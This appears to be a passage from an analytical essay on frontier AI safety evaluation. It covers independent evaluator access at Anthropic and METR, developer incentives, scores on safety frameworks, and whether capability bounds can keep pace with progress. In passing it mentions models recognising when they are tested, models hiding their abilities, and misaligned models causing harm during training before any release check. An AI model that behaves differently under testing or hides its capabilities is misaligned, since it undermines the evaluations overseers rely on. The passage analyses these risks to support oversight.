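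Better access has changed conclusions. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's February argument about automated research without the private evidence it received. Yet when METR got much closer access that autumn, both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine the evidence, as one would expect if a theory were missing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If these evaluators examine the same evidence independently and still disagree, lack of access will be a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement.

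**Incentives and secrecy.** *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers cannot ensure safety by testing themselves, because they profit from deployment. Anthropic's record includes several episodes that fit this argument. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 on middle-zone scores, changed its threshold for critical failures after a near miss, and surveyed staff with a form whose lowest answer was "below 50 per cent". Anthropic could have fixed these faults without new science. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the median company a score of 18 per cent, but estimates that a company adopting the best practices already in use among its competitors would score 54 per cent. These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

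The breakdown of scores supports both explanations, incentives and the lack of a theory. A company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20 per cent, so most developers are neglecting methods that exist. On risk analysis, the same company would score only 39 per cent, which suggests that good methods are scarcer there. Incentives also do not easily explain why companies adopted precautionary safeguards that delayed or restricted their own products.

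On the most pessimistic view, no bound is possible, because any method will be out of date by the time testers have validated it. The laboratory trial is consistent with this, since stronger models came out before it ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models increasingly recognise tests, so a test that was accurate for one model may mislead for the next. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before any check at release. Positive findings such as Astra's are still valid, however, because they showed that the ability exists.

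A bound is still possible when capabilities grow quickly. If the best models gain at most 0.67 units a year on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, a developer that tests every three months needs a margin of about 0.17 units for growth between tests, plus an allowance for measurement error and sudden jumps. This would work for a model that does not hide its abilities, provided someone first established where on the scale models become dangerous.
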